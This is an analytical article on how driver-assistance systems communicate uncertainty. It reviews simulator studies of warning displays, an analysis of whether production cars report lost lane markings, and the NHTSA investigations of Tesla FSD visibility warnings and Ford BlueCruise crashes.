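The 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet in the centre console. Visibility varied in four steps between about 1,000 metres and 90 metres. One group saw a beating heart with a number beside it, which ranged from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The other group saw no such display. At the end, in thick fog, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane and the car asked the driver to take over 7 seconds before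 impact.

| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The shortest time to collision is the smallest margin, at any point, before the vehicles would collide if they continued as they were. Drivers with the heartbeat kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply. They did not respond significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from what they already knew about the traffic. They spent 22 percentage points more of their time watching the road in the 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, than in the previous 40 seconds. The other group's attention did not change significantly.

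Drivers' trust changed with the fog only in the group with the heartbeat, although both groups could see the fog through the windscreen. This is surprising, since many of the Swedish drivers in the earlier survey had learned to switch lane keeping off in bad weather. The simulator drivers had much less experience with the system and may not have realized that the fog could impair its sensors as well as their own view.

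The heartbeat also made supervision more tiring. Drivers who had it reported more effort and, shortly before the takeover, spent about 12% of their time looking at the display instead of the road. Even in clear air, they completed fewer search tasks than drivers without it. In interviews, they said they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking over months of safe driving, and recommend displays that work at the edge of the driver's vision.

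Alerts with the same purpose can distract drivers to different degrees depending on their format. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) tested two displays that warn drivers against unsafe overtaking on country roads, one focused on monitoring and the other on scheduling. Participants found the monitoring display significantly less distracting. They rated driving without an assistant worst but disagreed about which display was best. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

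Alarms are the obvious alternative to a continuous display. Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* compared the two in a simulator study with 50 participants. Drivers who saw uncertainty information while driving understood the system better and adjusted their trust more appropriately than drivers with conventional alarms. A continuous display gives a driver many chances to learn when the system performs poorly, while a rare alarm may give only one. But an alarm can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, so a car would do best with a quiet display that helps the driver learn, plus an audible alarm for emergencies.

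### When the display is wrong

The heartbeat display in the fog experiment was never wrong, because the researchers calculated it from the visibility they had set. A production car would have to calculate it from a model's estimate. If the model estimated a 0.5% chance of failure in sleet when the true chance was 10%, the display would show a calm heartbeat.

The harm from a falsely calm display depends on how drivers respond to a calm one. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers with the display trusted the system no more in clear air than the group without it, and checked the driving more often, so a falsely calm heartbeat might have been little worse for them than no display. Drivers with Helldin's bars used the information to look away for longer, which could be dangerous if the bars falsely showed low uncertainty. The better a display works on ordinary days, the more reason drivers have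 to rely on it to decide when to look away.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, came close to testing a wrong display directly. Their 48 drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car through six failures in which it gave no alarm, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The drivers were split into four groups:

- One group had no display.
- A second saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around the objects the system had detected.
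- A third saw the path that the car was about to take.
- The fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

When the system failed, the displays reflected its mistake. They showed no box around the hazard, a planned path straight through it, or both.

After events in which the system had failed, drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust in the system 15.5 points higher than those with no display, on a scale where the ratings ran from 0 to 91. The difference was 20.8 points for drivers who saw both the path and the boxes. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, but they raised the drivers' rated awareness of the situation by 0.61 points on a scale up to 7. Adding the path to the boxes lowered awareness again, perhaps because the windscreen became too crowded.

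The drivers took over in 186 of 218 failures, or 85%, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, because drivers who rated their awareness higher took over more often. That is possible, but drivers gave the ratings after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware as a result. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Darkness had a clearer effect, with fewer successful takeovers at night.

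Still, the boxes have an advantage over a number. A driver who sees a pedestrian without a box knows that something is wrong, without having to rely on the system's estimate of its own confidence. No one can check a confidence of 97% by looking through the windscreen. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* cites the related objection that abstract displays may hide where the uncertainty comes from. A lane-keeping display could draw the detected lane line over the road, so that the driver would notice if it followed a seam of tar. Both displays work only if the driver is looking, and the driver can't notice a missing box around a pedestrian who is still hidden.

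A confidence score can also be least informative when the person and the system disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, which is about trivia rather than driving, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. The players gave their own answer first and then saw the agents' answers with confidence scores. When people and agents disagreed, choosing by the displayed confidence was barely better than chance. In one round, an agent gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence and another gave the right one with 87%.

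A driver needs the display most in a similar disagreement, when the road looks strange but the system reports no problem. The trivia players, however, had time to discuss their answer and lost only points if they were wrong. The earlier city-photograph experiments suggest that telling drivers the figure is biased may not help either. A maker should therefore test a display's accuracy in the conditions where it is supposed to alert drivers, and leave the figure out if it is no better than a guess there.

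### Telling drivers in advance

A maker can also explain the system's limits before the first trip, without adding alarms or displays. To test how much difference an introduction makes, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction matters*, gave forty people one of two introductions before a 17-minute ride in a simulated highly automated car.

According to *Driver Research*, an article by the simulator company FAAC, both groups watched the same basic video, but one group's version ended with a driver taking over. That group then read that a takeover could be needed at any time, while the other read that it was possible but unlikely. In a two-minute practice drive, the first group had to take over at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle, and the second took over on an empty road.

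The group with the more reassuring introduction later looked at the road less. In a critical situation, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. At 110 km/h, a car travels 35 metres in 1.15 seconds, so a few minutes of introduction made as much difference as several of the technical remedies.

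The experiment cannot show which part of the introduction mattered. The cautious group had already practised an emergency, and the meta-analysis found that earlier takeovers make later ones faster, so words alone might help much less. The test also came within minutes of the introduction, whereas an owner may first see the system fail a year after reading the manual. The drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track had also been told to supervise the car.

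Even experiencing a failure may not have a lasting effect on drivers. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) had people complete three simulated drives with a system that let them do other things. After a failure in the third drive, their trust dropped at once but later recovered fully, and their extra monitoring stopped almost as soon as the failure did. If a system fails only in sleet, it is reasonable for trust to recover on a dry road. But the driver must remember the lesson when the sleet returns, and an introduction to the system cannot tell the driver when it is performing poorly.

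### Adapting the warning to the driver

A camera that watches the driver can help the car decide when to warn. A missed warning is less serious if the driver is likely to notice the problem anyway. Suppose we rate the harm of a missed warning at 99 when the driver is looking at a phone and 19 when the driver is watching the road, and the harm of a false alarm at 1. The car would then warn the distracted driver when the probability of failure is above 1%, and the attentive driver when it is above 5%. At 3%, it would warn only the driver with the phone, so attentive drivers would get fewer false alarms.

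The car can also adjust how early it warns the driver, based on how long they are likely to need to take over. Liang and colleagues found that gaze and physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel, were the best-established predictors of takeover time. Heart rate and similar signals are less reliable, and the researchers suggest treating them as optional. Suppose the car predicts that an attentive driver needs 2 seconds and a distracted one needs 5, and it adds a 6-second buffer to each. At 110 km/h, it must warn the attentive driver 244 metres before the problem and the distracted driver 336 metres before it. The car can warn that early about fog shown on a weather map, but it can hardly do so for an object its camera has yet to detect.

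The adjustment can go wrong with drivers who watch the road but are not ready to act, like the high-trust drivers on the test track. A system that raised its warning threshold because they were looking at the road would have withheld the warning from drivers who needed it. Steering input might identify these drivers better than gaze, but on a straight road a ready driver and a passive one may both hold the wheel still.

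### Comparing trust with trustworthiness

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how much the driver trusts the system and step in when that trust exceeds what the system deserves. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) cites several attempts to estimate drivers' trust in real time, including one for Level 2 cars. The most detailed recent account of this approach in operation comes from outside driving. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built it into a chatbot that helps with hiring, finance and legal work, and tested it on 15 people.

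Their software calculates a gap,

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness of the system,

with both estimates between 0 and 1. A gap above a threshold counts as overtrust, and a gap below minus the threshold as undertrust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring, on the principle that riskier tasks need closer watching. Trust came mainly from whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, and partly from their own ratings. For trustworthiness, a hidden researcher inserted faults into the answers and entered how serious each one was.

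In a car, the same calculation might put a driver's trust at 0.9 and the system's trustworthiness in fog at 0.6. The gap of 0.3 would trigger an alert. If the system's trustworthiness were 0.92 on a clear road, the car would not alert the same driver.

The test exposed several problems to consider before trying this in a car. When the software detected overtrust and displayed only a standard message to check the output, the estimate of trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. It also stayed the same in 16 of 25 cases where faults were inserted. The thresholds were far too sensitive and would have triggered action in 103 of the 144 recorded steps. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest triggers, because the gaps in those tasks happened to be smaller.

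Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but largely because the software counts a correction as evidence that the system is more trustworthy. The closest equivalent in a car would be slowing down or leaving more distance to the vehicle ahead, which makes the system safer without the driver having to change their mind. The sample was small and the researchers chose when to intervene, so the figures cannot show which measures work. Ding and colleagues present them as a description of the software and do not generalise to its users.

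To apply the idea to driving, the car would have to estimate the driver's trust without interrupting to ask questions, and how much the driver relies on the system is an imperfect measure of trust. A more basic problem is that the car compares the driver's trust with its estimate of its own trustworthiness, which may be wrong. If the system rates its trustworthiness in fog at 0.9 when it should be 0.6, a driver with a trust of 0.9 appears perfectly calibrated, and the car does nothing.

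The chatbot had a version of this problem from the start. Its initial value for trustworthiness was 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, while people's trust began at 0.66 on average. The software therefore classified every session as undertrust before anyone had asked a question, and its message for undertrust was that people could rely on the system. A car that took its initial value from average test results would make the same mistake in fog and encourage a cautious driver to relax.

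## Do production cars report when they cannot see the lane?

Even a well-designed warning is useless if the car does not report that it has lost the lane markings. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published what they believe is the first real-world evidence on this from production cars. On difficult roads, the lane status across 13 models was "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds when the researchers estimated that the markings were hard to perceive. That estimate depends heavily on another camera system, which can be wrong.

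### The recordings

The status messages the researchers decoded come from a public collection described in *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025). It contains 389 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three experienced drivers recorded 83% of it, mostly with lane keeping on, in cars they rented at Tampa airport in Florida. Volunteers around the world contributed the rest.

A device behind the windscreen filmed the road, logged the messages and ran openpilot's lane model without steering the car. GPT-4o then labelled the weather, light and lane markings in the video. On a sample of 2,000 images, its labels matched human labels more than 94% of the time, although it tended to rate conditions as worse than people did.

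Yang and colleagues used OpenLKA-Failure, a subset of the collection. According to *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, it contains driving in which openpilot placed the car more than 25 centimetres from the centre of the lane or lane keeping disengaged. The results therefore describe difficult driving rather than average trips.

Of the 41 models in this part, only 16 broadcast a lane status that the researchers could decode. They removed three of those 16, including the Toyota Alphard, which they dropped because its status never changed. If they decoded that status correctly, the Alphard had the least informative display, and leaving it out makes the overall result look better. The final sample had 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of data from eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundai models and one Honda model, which accounted for only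 74 minutes.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Nobody knows in which of these seconds the markings were really hard to perceive. The researchers' method, CANDID-LKA, therefore compares three signals, each of which can be wrong:

- The displayed status reads "not detected".
- Openpilot's confidence in the lane line is below 0.5.
- Within the next 3 seconds, the driver turns the wheel with unusual force, above the 95th percentile for that car.

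A latent-class model treats these signals like three imperfect medical tests for the same illness. Here the illness is a "degraded" second, one in which the markings are hard to perceive. Each signal has a sensitivity, the share of degraded seconds in which it is present, and a specificity, the share of other seconds in which it is absent. If π is the share of degraded seconds, the probability of any combination of the three signals is

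P(combination) = π × a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − π) × b₁b₂b₃.

For a signal that is present, a is its sensitivity and b is 1 minus its specificity. For a signal that is absent, a is 1 minus its sensitivity and b is its specificity. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the signals' errors are independent.

The invented counts below show how this works. Of 10,000 seconds, 2,000 are degraded. The status reads "not detected" in half of those and, wrongly, in 10% of the other 8,000. The researchers would see every column except the last.

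| Status "not detected" | Openpilot unsure | Forceful steering | Seconds | Of which degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 244 | 240 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 596 | 560 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 136 | 60 |
| Yes | No | No | 824 | 140 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 276 | 240 |
| No | Yes | No | 884 | 560 |
| No | No | Yes | 744 | 60 |
| No | No | No | 6,296 | 140 |

The status reads "not detected" in 18% of all seconds and openpilot is unsure in 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 3.6% of seconds, but they coincide in 8.4%, an excess of 0.048. The excess is 0.0128 for the status and steering, and 0.024 for openpilot and steering. If degraded markings are the only reason for these excesses, the excesses show how strongly each signal responds to such markings. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out how to get the error rates directly from such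 figures. For the status, the strength of the response is

√(0.048 × 0.0128 / 0.024) = 0.16.

The share of degraded seconds depends on how the three signals vary together. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, one subtracts each signal's average, multiplies the three results for every second and takes the mean, which is 0.00576. Dividing this by √(0.048 × 0.0128 × 0.024) gives V = 1.5, and then

π = ½ − √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.20.

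The error rates of the status follow:

sensitivity = 0.18 + 0.16 × √(0.8/0.2) = 0.50

wrong reports = 0.18 − 0.16 × √(0.2/0.8) = 0.10.

The invented table is based on these rates, although the calculation never used the table's last column. Yang and colleagues fitted the same kind of model by computer, starting from ten random guesses and improving each one step by step.

### What the cars reported

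The table gives the main results. A low-confidence episode is a period of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stays below 0.5. A silent second is one in which the status is "detected" although openpilot's confidence is below 0.5.

| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds reported | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| 95% confidence interval | 34–62% | 20–67% | 33–63% | 75–89% |
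| Other seconds wrongly reported | 16% | 25% | 11% | 2% |
| Low-confidence episodes without any report | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

Openpilot's confidence was low in 80% of the degraded seconds. When a car reported a lost lane during an episode, the median delay was zero seconds. Averaging the status over a shorter period would therefore do little to reduce the time without a report, because the typical failure is a missing report rather than a late one.

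Many "not detected" readings were also wrong. Only 30% came in degraded seconds, and the share would be lower in ordinary driving, where such seconds are rarer. Toyota's status read "not detected" in a quarter of the seconds with adequate markings, so some of its correct reports may be coincidences. Agreement with openpilot, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12 for Toyota's status, 0.26 for Hyundai's and 0.57 for Honda's.

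The status did not reliably follow the condition of the markings either. With other conditions held equal, Hyundai's status read "not detected" in 14% of seconds on clear markings and 23% on faded ones, and Honda's share rose from 5% to 9%. Toyota's share fell from 31% to 21%, although this difference was only borderline statistically significant, but it rose to 55% when something covered the markings.

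One reason is that the share of time spent in "not detected" combines two things, how often the status switches to it and how long it stays there:

share = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate).

A car that keeps the line for 100 seconds on average and then takes 25 seconds to find it again is without it 25 / (100 + 25) = 20% of the time. A car that keeps it for 20 seconds and takes 5 seconds to find it again has the same percentage, but its driver sees the icon change five times as often. Toyota's status switched to "not detected" about as often on faded markings as on clear ones, but seemed to switch back sooner. Hyundai's median outage lasted 14 seconds on faded markings and 5 seconds on clear ones. Some outages were longer than the data show, because each clip ended after a minute.

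### When both cameras make the same mistake

The latent-class estimate depends on the assumption that the signals err independently. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that this assumption often fails for medical tests that work in a similar way. The car's camera and openpilot's camera look through the same windscreen at the same road, and both systems look for lane lines.

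Suppose that for another 1,000 seconds, both systems confidently follow a seam of tar and the driver does not react. In the invented table, these seconds all go into the bottom row, where nothing seems wrong. The status has now reported only 1,000 of 3,000 degraded seconds, or 33%, but the same formulas still give a sensitivity of 49%. The method cannot detect confident errors that both cameras share, and unfamiliar scenes are likely to produce such errors.

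Pepe and Janes show the same bias in real data from three hearing tests on 666 people whose true condition was known. The latent-class model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, when 42% did, and it overstated the tests' accuracy. Three tests are too few to check from the data alone whether the assumption holds.

Yang and colleagues therefore repeated their estimate while allowing the status and openpilot to share errors. At 25%, 50% and 100% of the largest possible correlation, the overall sensitivity was 42%, 39% and 45%. All three are below 47%, which supports their conclusion that shared errors make the status look better than it is. Oddly, the estimate rises again at the strongest correlation, and the paper does not explain why.

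This check does not account for errors that openpilot shares with the steering signal. In a sharp turn, the driver has to steer harder, and openpilot's confidence also tends to fall. The two signals can coincide even when the markings are visible, and the model treats this agreement as evidence that both detect degraded markings.

The main result hardly depends on the steering signal. Openpilot's confidence was below 0.5 in 4,054 seconds, and the status was "not detected" in 1,818 of them, or 45%. This is almost the same as the model's 47% because the model's "degraded" seconds are largely those in which openpilot was unsure. Changing openpilot's threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 moved the model's estimate only from 50% to 45%. The comparison with openpilot's 80% is unfair, since openpilot's own confidence largely determined which seconds counted as degraded. The safest reading of the study is that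 these cars reported a lost lane less than half of the time when openpilot was unsure of it.

### Is Honda really better?

Honda's result is encouraging because it suggests that a production car can report most of the difficult seconds without many false reports. But it comes from one car model, and only about 5% of its seconds, a few minutes of driving, were degraded. When the researchers kept only every fifth second to reduce repetition, the estimate for Honda rose from 79% to 95%, while the others barely changed. The Honda recordings also included no wet roads.

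The makers' signals also differ in meaning. The researchers applied a threshold of 0.5 to Honda's probability, as they did to openpilot's. Two probabilities with the same threshold may agree more easily than a probability and a coarse display state. If Honda's dashboard changes at a different threshold, the 79% figure does not describe what the driver sees.

The researchers counted only level 0 of Hyundai's signal as "not detected", but *Empirical Performance Evaluation*, which used the same collection, interprets level 2 as ambiguous or blurred detection. If that interpretation is right for Hyundai, the car had registered a problem in some of its silent seconds, but the researchers grouped them with the clear detections.

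"Detected" may also refer to the edge of the road rather than a painted line. In Toyota's manual for the 2023 Camry, white lines on the display mean that the system recognises either lane lines or a road edge, such as a kerb or grass. Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist Operation* also mentions road edges. A car that has lost a worn line but is following the kerb could therefore correctly show "detected" while openpilot's confidence in the line is low, and the study would count this as a failure to report. Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* mentions only lane lines, so its status may be closer to what openpilot measured.

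A display that indicates no detected lane is ambiguous too. On the Camry, black lines can mean that the system does not recognise the lane or that it has temporarily switched itself off. Volvo was not part of the study, but its *Lane Keeping Aid display* lists three possible causes for one symbol: undetected lines, a speed that is too low or a road that is too narrow. A driver who sees that symbol on a slow street therefore cannot tell whether the camera has detected the lines.

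These differences make it premature to rank the brands. Yang and colleagues also say their comparison cannot isolate the effect of brand because the cars drove on different routes and in different regions.

### What happened in the silent seconds

A missing report matters most when the driver has left the steering to the car. The researchers counted the driver as in control if the average steering force over the next three seconds was above the car's median. By this measure, the driver was in control in 78% of the seconds with no report, usually in a sharp turn at low speed.

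The other 22% came to 500 seconds, or 48 seconds per hour of driving. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane over the next three seconds. The comparison group was seconds in which the status was "detected", openpilot was confident, and the driver was also not in control.

| Driver not in control | Silent seconds | Comparison seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed | 36 km/h | 92 km/h |
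| On straight road | 64% | 83% |
| Median variation in position | 12.2 cm | 4.2 cm |
| Moved more than 50 cm sideways | 46% | 6% |

After adjusting for speed, car model and the sideways acceleration the road required, the researchers still found 5.4 centimetres (about 60%) more variation after silent seconds. On straight road alone, the difference was 6.4 centimetres.

Part of this movement may be measurement error, because the positions come from openpilot, and a silent second is by definition one in which openpilot is unsure where the line is. If the car's true variation was 4.2 centimetres, random errors of about 8.6 centimetres in openpilot's readings would raise the measured variation by 5.4 centimetres, to 9.6 (√(4.2² + 8.6²) ≈ 9.6). Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best. But openpilot was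 unsure in those silent seconds too, so this check is weaker than it sounds. They suggest repeating the measurement with precise satellite positioning and a detailed map.

The choice of clips could exaggerate the link further. One reason for including a clip was that openpilot estimated a large deviation, so a clip could enter the sample because openpilot misplaced the line. Low confidence and apparent sideways movement would then occur together more often in the sample than in ordinary driving.

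The car also may not have been steering in all 500 seconds. According to the makers' manuals, Hyundai's Lane Keeping Assist works from about 60 km/h and Honda's system from about 72 km/h, well above the median speed of 36 km/h. Other functions may have been helping. For example, Hyundai's *LFA Operation* describes a lane-centring function that can follow the vehicle ahead and has no stated minimum speed. But a person driving slowly along a straight street also needs little force on the wheel, so the study would count that person as not in control.

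The researchers based the threshold on Toyota's records, which show when lane keeping was steering. Steering force was above 79 units in a quarter of the seconds when lane keeping was steering, and below 85 in a quarter of the seconds when the driver was. Even a threshold between these values can therefore misclassify up to a quarter of each group. The researchers used the same rule for Hyundai and Honda without reporting a similar check.

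### Why this is not evidence of overtrust

Drivers were steering because of the road, whatever the display showed. Forceful steering was 1.65 times as likely after the display read "not detected" as after it read "detected", as one might expect if drivers relied on it. But forceful steering was even more common after silent seconds, following 27% of them, compared with 6% of seconds in which the display read "detected" and openpilot was confident. Once the researchers accounted for how sharply the road turned, both differences disappeared or reversed, and what was left was not statistically significant.

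The study did not record where drivers were looking or what they believed the car could do, so it cannot identify overtrust or mode confusion. Members of the research team also did much of the driving. They were testing lane keeping and knew it might fail, so they may have watched the road more closely than an owner driving to work would. *BATON* (2026), a newer collection recorded with the same kind of device, includes video of both the driver and the road. Researchers could use it to check whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone during a silent second.

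## What have crash investigations found about missing warnings?

The lane-status recordings measured how often cars fail to report a problem, but not whether such failures lead to crashes. The US regulator NHTSA is examining that question for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, including on city streets, while the driver supervises. The investigation covers nine crashes in which FSD apparently failed to warn drivers in time that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free system involved a different problem, a limit that Ford had deliberately built into the car.

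### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The Tesla killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). At that point the investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars.

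NHTSA first suspected that FSD failed to detect poor visibility or respond to it properly. By March 2026 it had narrowed the suspected defect to the "degradation detection system", the software that should recognise when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. The change matters because any camera performs worse in thick fog, but a driver can compensate if warned early enough. Under the new definition, the defect is the missing warning, regardless of how well FSD drives in fog.

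Two more summaries with the same title followed in March 2026. In the summary that closed the first stage, NHTSA counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers had revealed additional crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

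The warning and the driving may have failed together because both depend on the same cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, so FSD has no second kind of sensor to check the cameras against. Tesla introduced the degradation detector through a software update during this change.

NHTSA opened the second stage, an engineering analysis, with a summary that extended the investigation to an estimated 3.2 million cars and added six recent incidents that may be related. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. It typically takes up to 18 months, so it could last until September 2027. NHTSA has raised concerns about FSD but has not yet concluded that it has a safety defect.

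### Tesla's two improvements

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. When NHTSA opened the second stage almost two years later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but not the other six, if it had been on the cars at the time. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated detectors.

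The other improvement changes how the car processes camera data. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a breakthrough it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. If this works as described, it would remove one cause of the problem instead of warning about it. But processing cannot restore a lane line where the sun has saturated the picture. Fog and dust are a separate problem because they scatter or block light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla how the feature works, which cars have it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

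### What an investigator needs to know

A missing warning can have several causes, and the crash reports alone do not show which one applies. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests. Complete answers would help locate the failure.

| Possible failure | Information requested |
|---|---|
| The detector did not recognise the fog, glare or dust | Number of such examples in its training, validation and test data; counts of its correct and wrong decisions |
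| Its confidence did not reach the level needed for an alert | The confidence threshold for each alert |
| The alert came too late | Times from the first view of the obstruction to recognition, alert and disengagement |
| The driver did not notice the alert | Its colour, size, loudness and duration; whether the driver can dismiss it |
| The driver expected FSD to cope | Tesla's public claims; its research on what owners believe |

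Whether these inputs were unfamiliar depends partly on how many training examples the detector had. If it learned from only a few hundred scenes with airborne dust, dust was close to an out-of-distribution input and more examples might help. If it learned from hundreds of thousands, the more likely causes are a badly chosen threshold or images that show too little of the road. NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so the second possibility is plausible, at least for glare and fog.

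NHTSA requested the counts of correct and wrong decisions for two detectors, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". These counts would give each detector's rates of misses and false alarms. As in the earlier sleet example, however, good totals can hide poor performance in a rarer condition such as dust. In the letter, NHTSA asks for the number of examples for each condition but does not explicitly ask for the number of errors for each.

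The confidence threshold would show how Tesla weighed false alarms against misses. NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, including whether the change increased misses. Fewer false alarms would look like an improvement in the update notes, even if the same change delayed warnings in fog.

NHTSA requested each timing interval separately. For example, a dust cloud might come into view 8 seconds before the car would hit a vehicle stopped inside it. If the software took 5 seconds to recognise the dust and another 1.5 seconds to alert the driver, the driver would have 1.5 seconds left, well below the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the 129 studies discussed earlier. If Tesla reported only the interval from recognition to alert, the system would seem fast, even though it had taken 5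 seconds to recognise the dust.

For each crash, NHTSA also requested the number of visibility alerts of three types: visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". A non-driver-facing alert would mean that the software had detected a problem without notifying the driver. Showing the driver that alert might help in such a case, but a better detector would not.

### From a red alert to a yellow one

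In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons, the measurements behind the decision, and any tests of whether drivers still recognised that they had to intervene.

A quieter alert can be reasonable if it also appears earlier, like the dashboard symbol in the earlier example of graded alerts. But it is not publicly known whether Tesla lowered the threshold when it changed the alert. If it didn't, the alert became easier to overlook without coming any sooner.

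It is also unclear how many of the nine crashes happened after the change. The fatal one happened before it, so the missing chime cannot explain that crash.

### What drivers may have believed

NHTSA says in the July 2026 letter that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), raises a similar concern that drivers may not realise they must decide whether conditions suit the system. Neither statement is a finding about what any particular driver believed.

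These two mistakes need different remedies. A driver who knows the rules but has not noticed the fog's effect on the cameras needs a timely alert, but one who thinks FSD can handle fog may ignore even a good alert.

The July letter lists 15 public statements, one from Tesla's website and 14 posts on X by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk. Several concern the same conditions as the crashes. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When someone posted that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". In another post, Tesla cited the distance its cars cover as the reason FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

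That last claim is about unfamiliar inputs, and it does not follow from the distance. A large fleet will record more rare events, but the model still has to learn the right response to each, and some will be missing from the data. The claim may also lead drivers to relax in unfamiliar scenes, where a trained model is least reliable.

NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in testing or use, whether the statement implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to revise it. Separately, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess how well owners' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility, which comes close to asking Tesla to measure overtrust.

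In a May 2024 e-mail attached to the first letter, an NHTSA official had already objected that Tesla was reposting videos and stories of disengaged drivers, including one about a man who used FSD to get to hospital during a heart attack. The official warned that such posts might lead viewers to see FSD as a chauffeur or robotaxi.

Tesla told NHTSA in April 2024 that it uses its owner's manual, the car's display and a YouTube video to tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant. The phrase "Drives for You" on its website also has a footnote saying that FSD requires active supervision. These instructions are correct, but drivers cannot learn from them when fog is too thick for the cameras.

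It is unknown how much the advertising contributed to the crashes. NHTSA has not said whether the nine drivers had seen any of the posts, and those in the May 2024 e-mail appeared months after the fatal crash. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe because German regulators considered the old name misleading, but has kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

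### Ford's limit at 62 mph

The Ford crashes happened at night, eight days apart, in early 2024. In both, Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was steering and controlling the speed. In San Antonio, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 120 km/h hit a car standing in the middle lane of a motorway and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 117 km/h and killed their drivers. In each case, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, much as in the Volvo test-track experiments. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before the impact, according to the NTSB, the US transport safety board.

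According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to react to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or faster, because radar and camera software can mistake harmless things for stationary obstacles at long distances. Even if the system had correctly identified the stopped car with a confidence of 0.99, the cruise control would not have braked for it, and better calibration or a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have made it brake.

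The speed limit in the Philadelphia roadworks was 45 mph. A driver who obeyed it would have been well below 62 mph, and Ford's software would have allowed cruise control to respond to the stationary cars. In San Antonio the limit was 70 mph, so a driver could obey it and still be travelling too fast for cruise control to respond.

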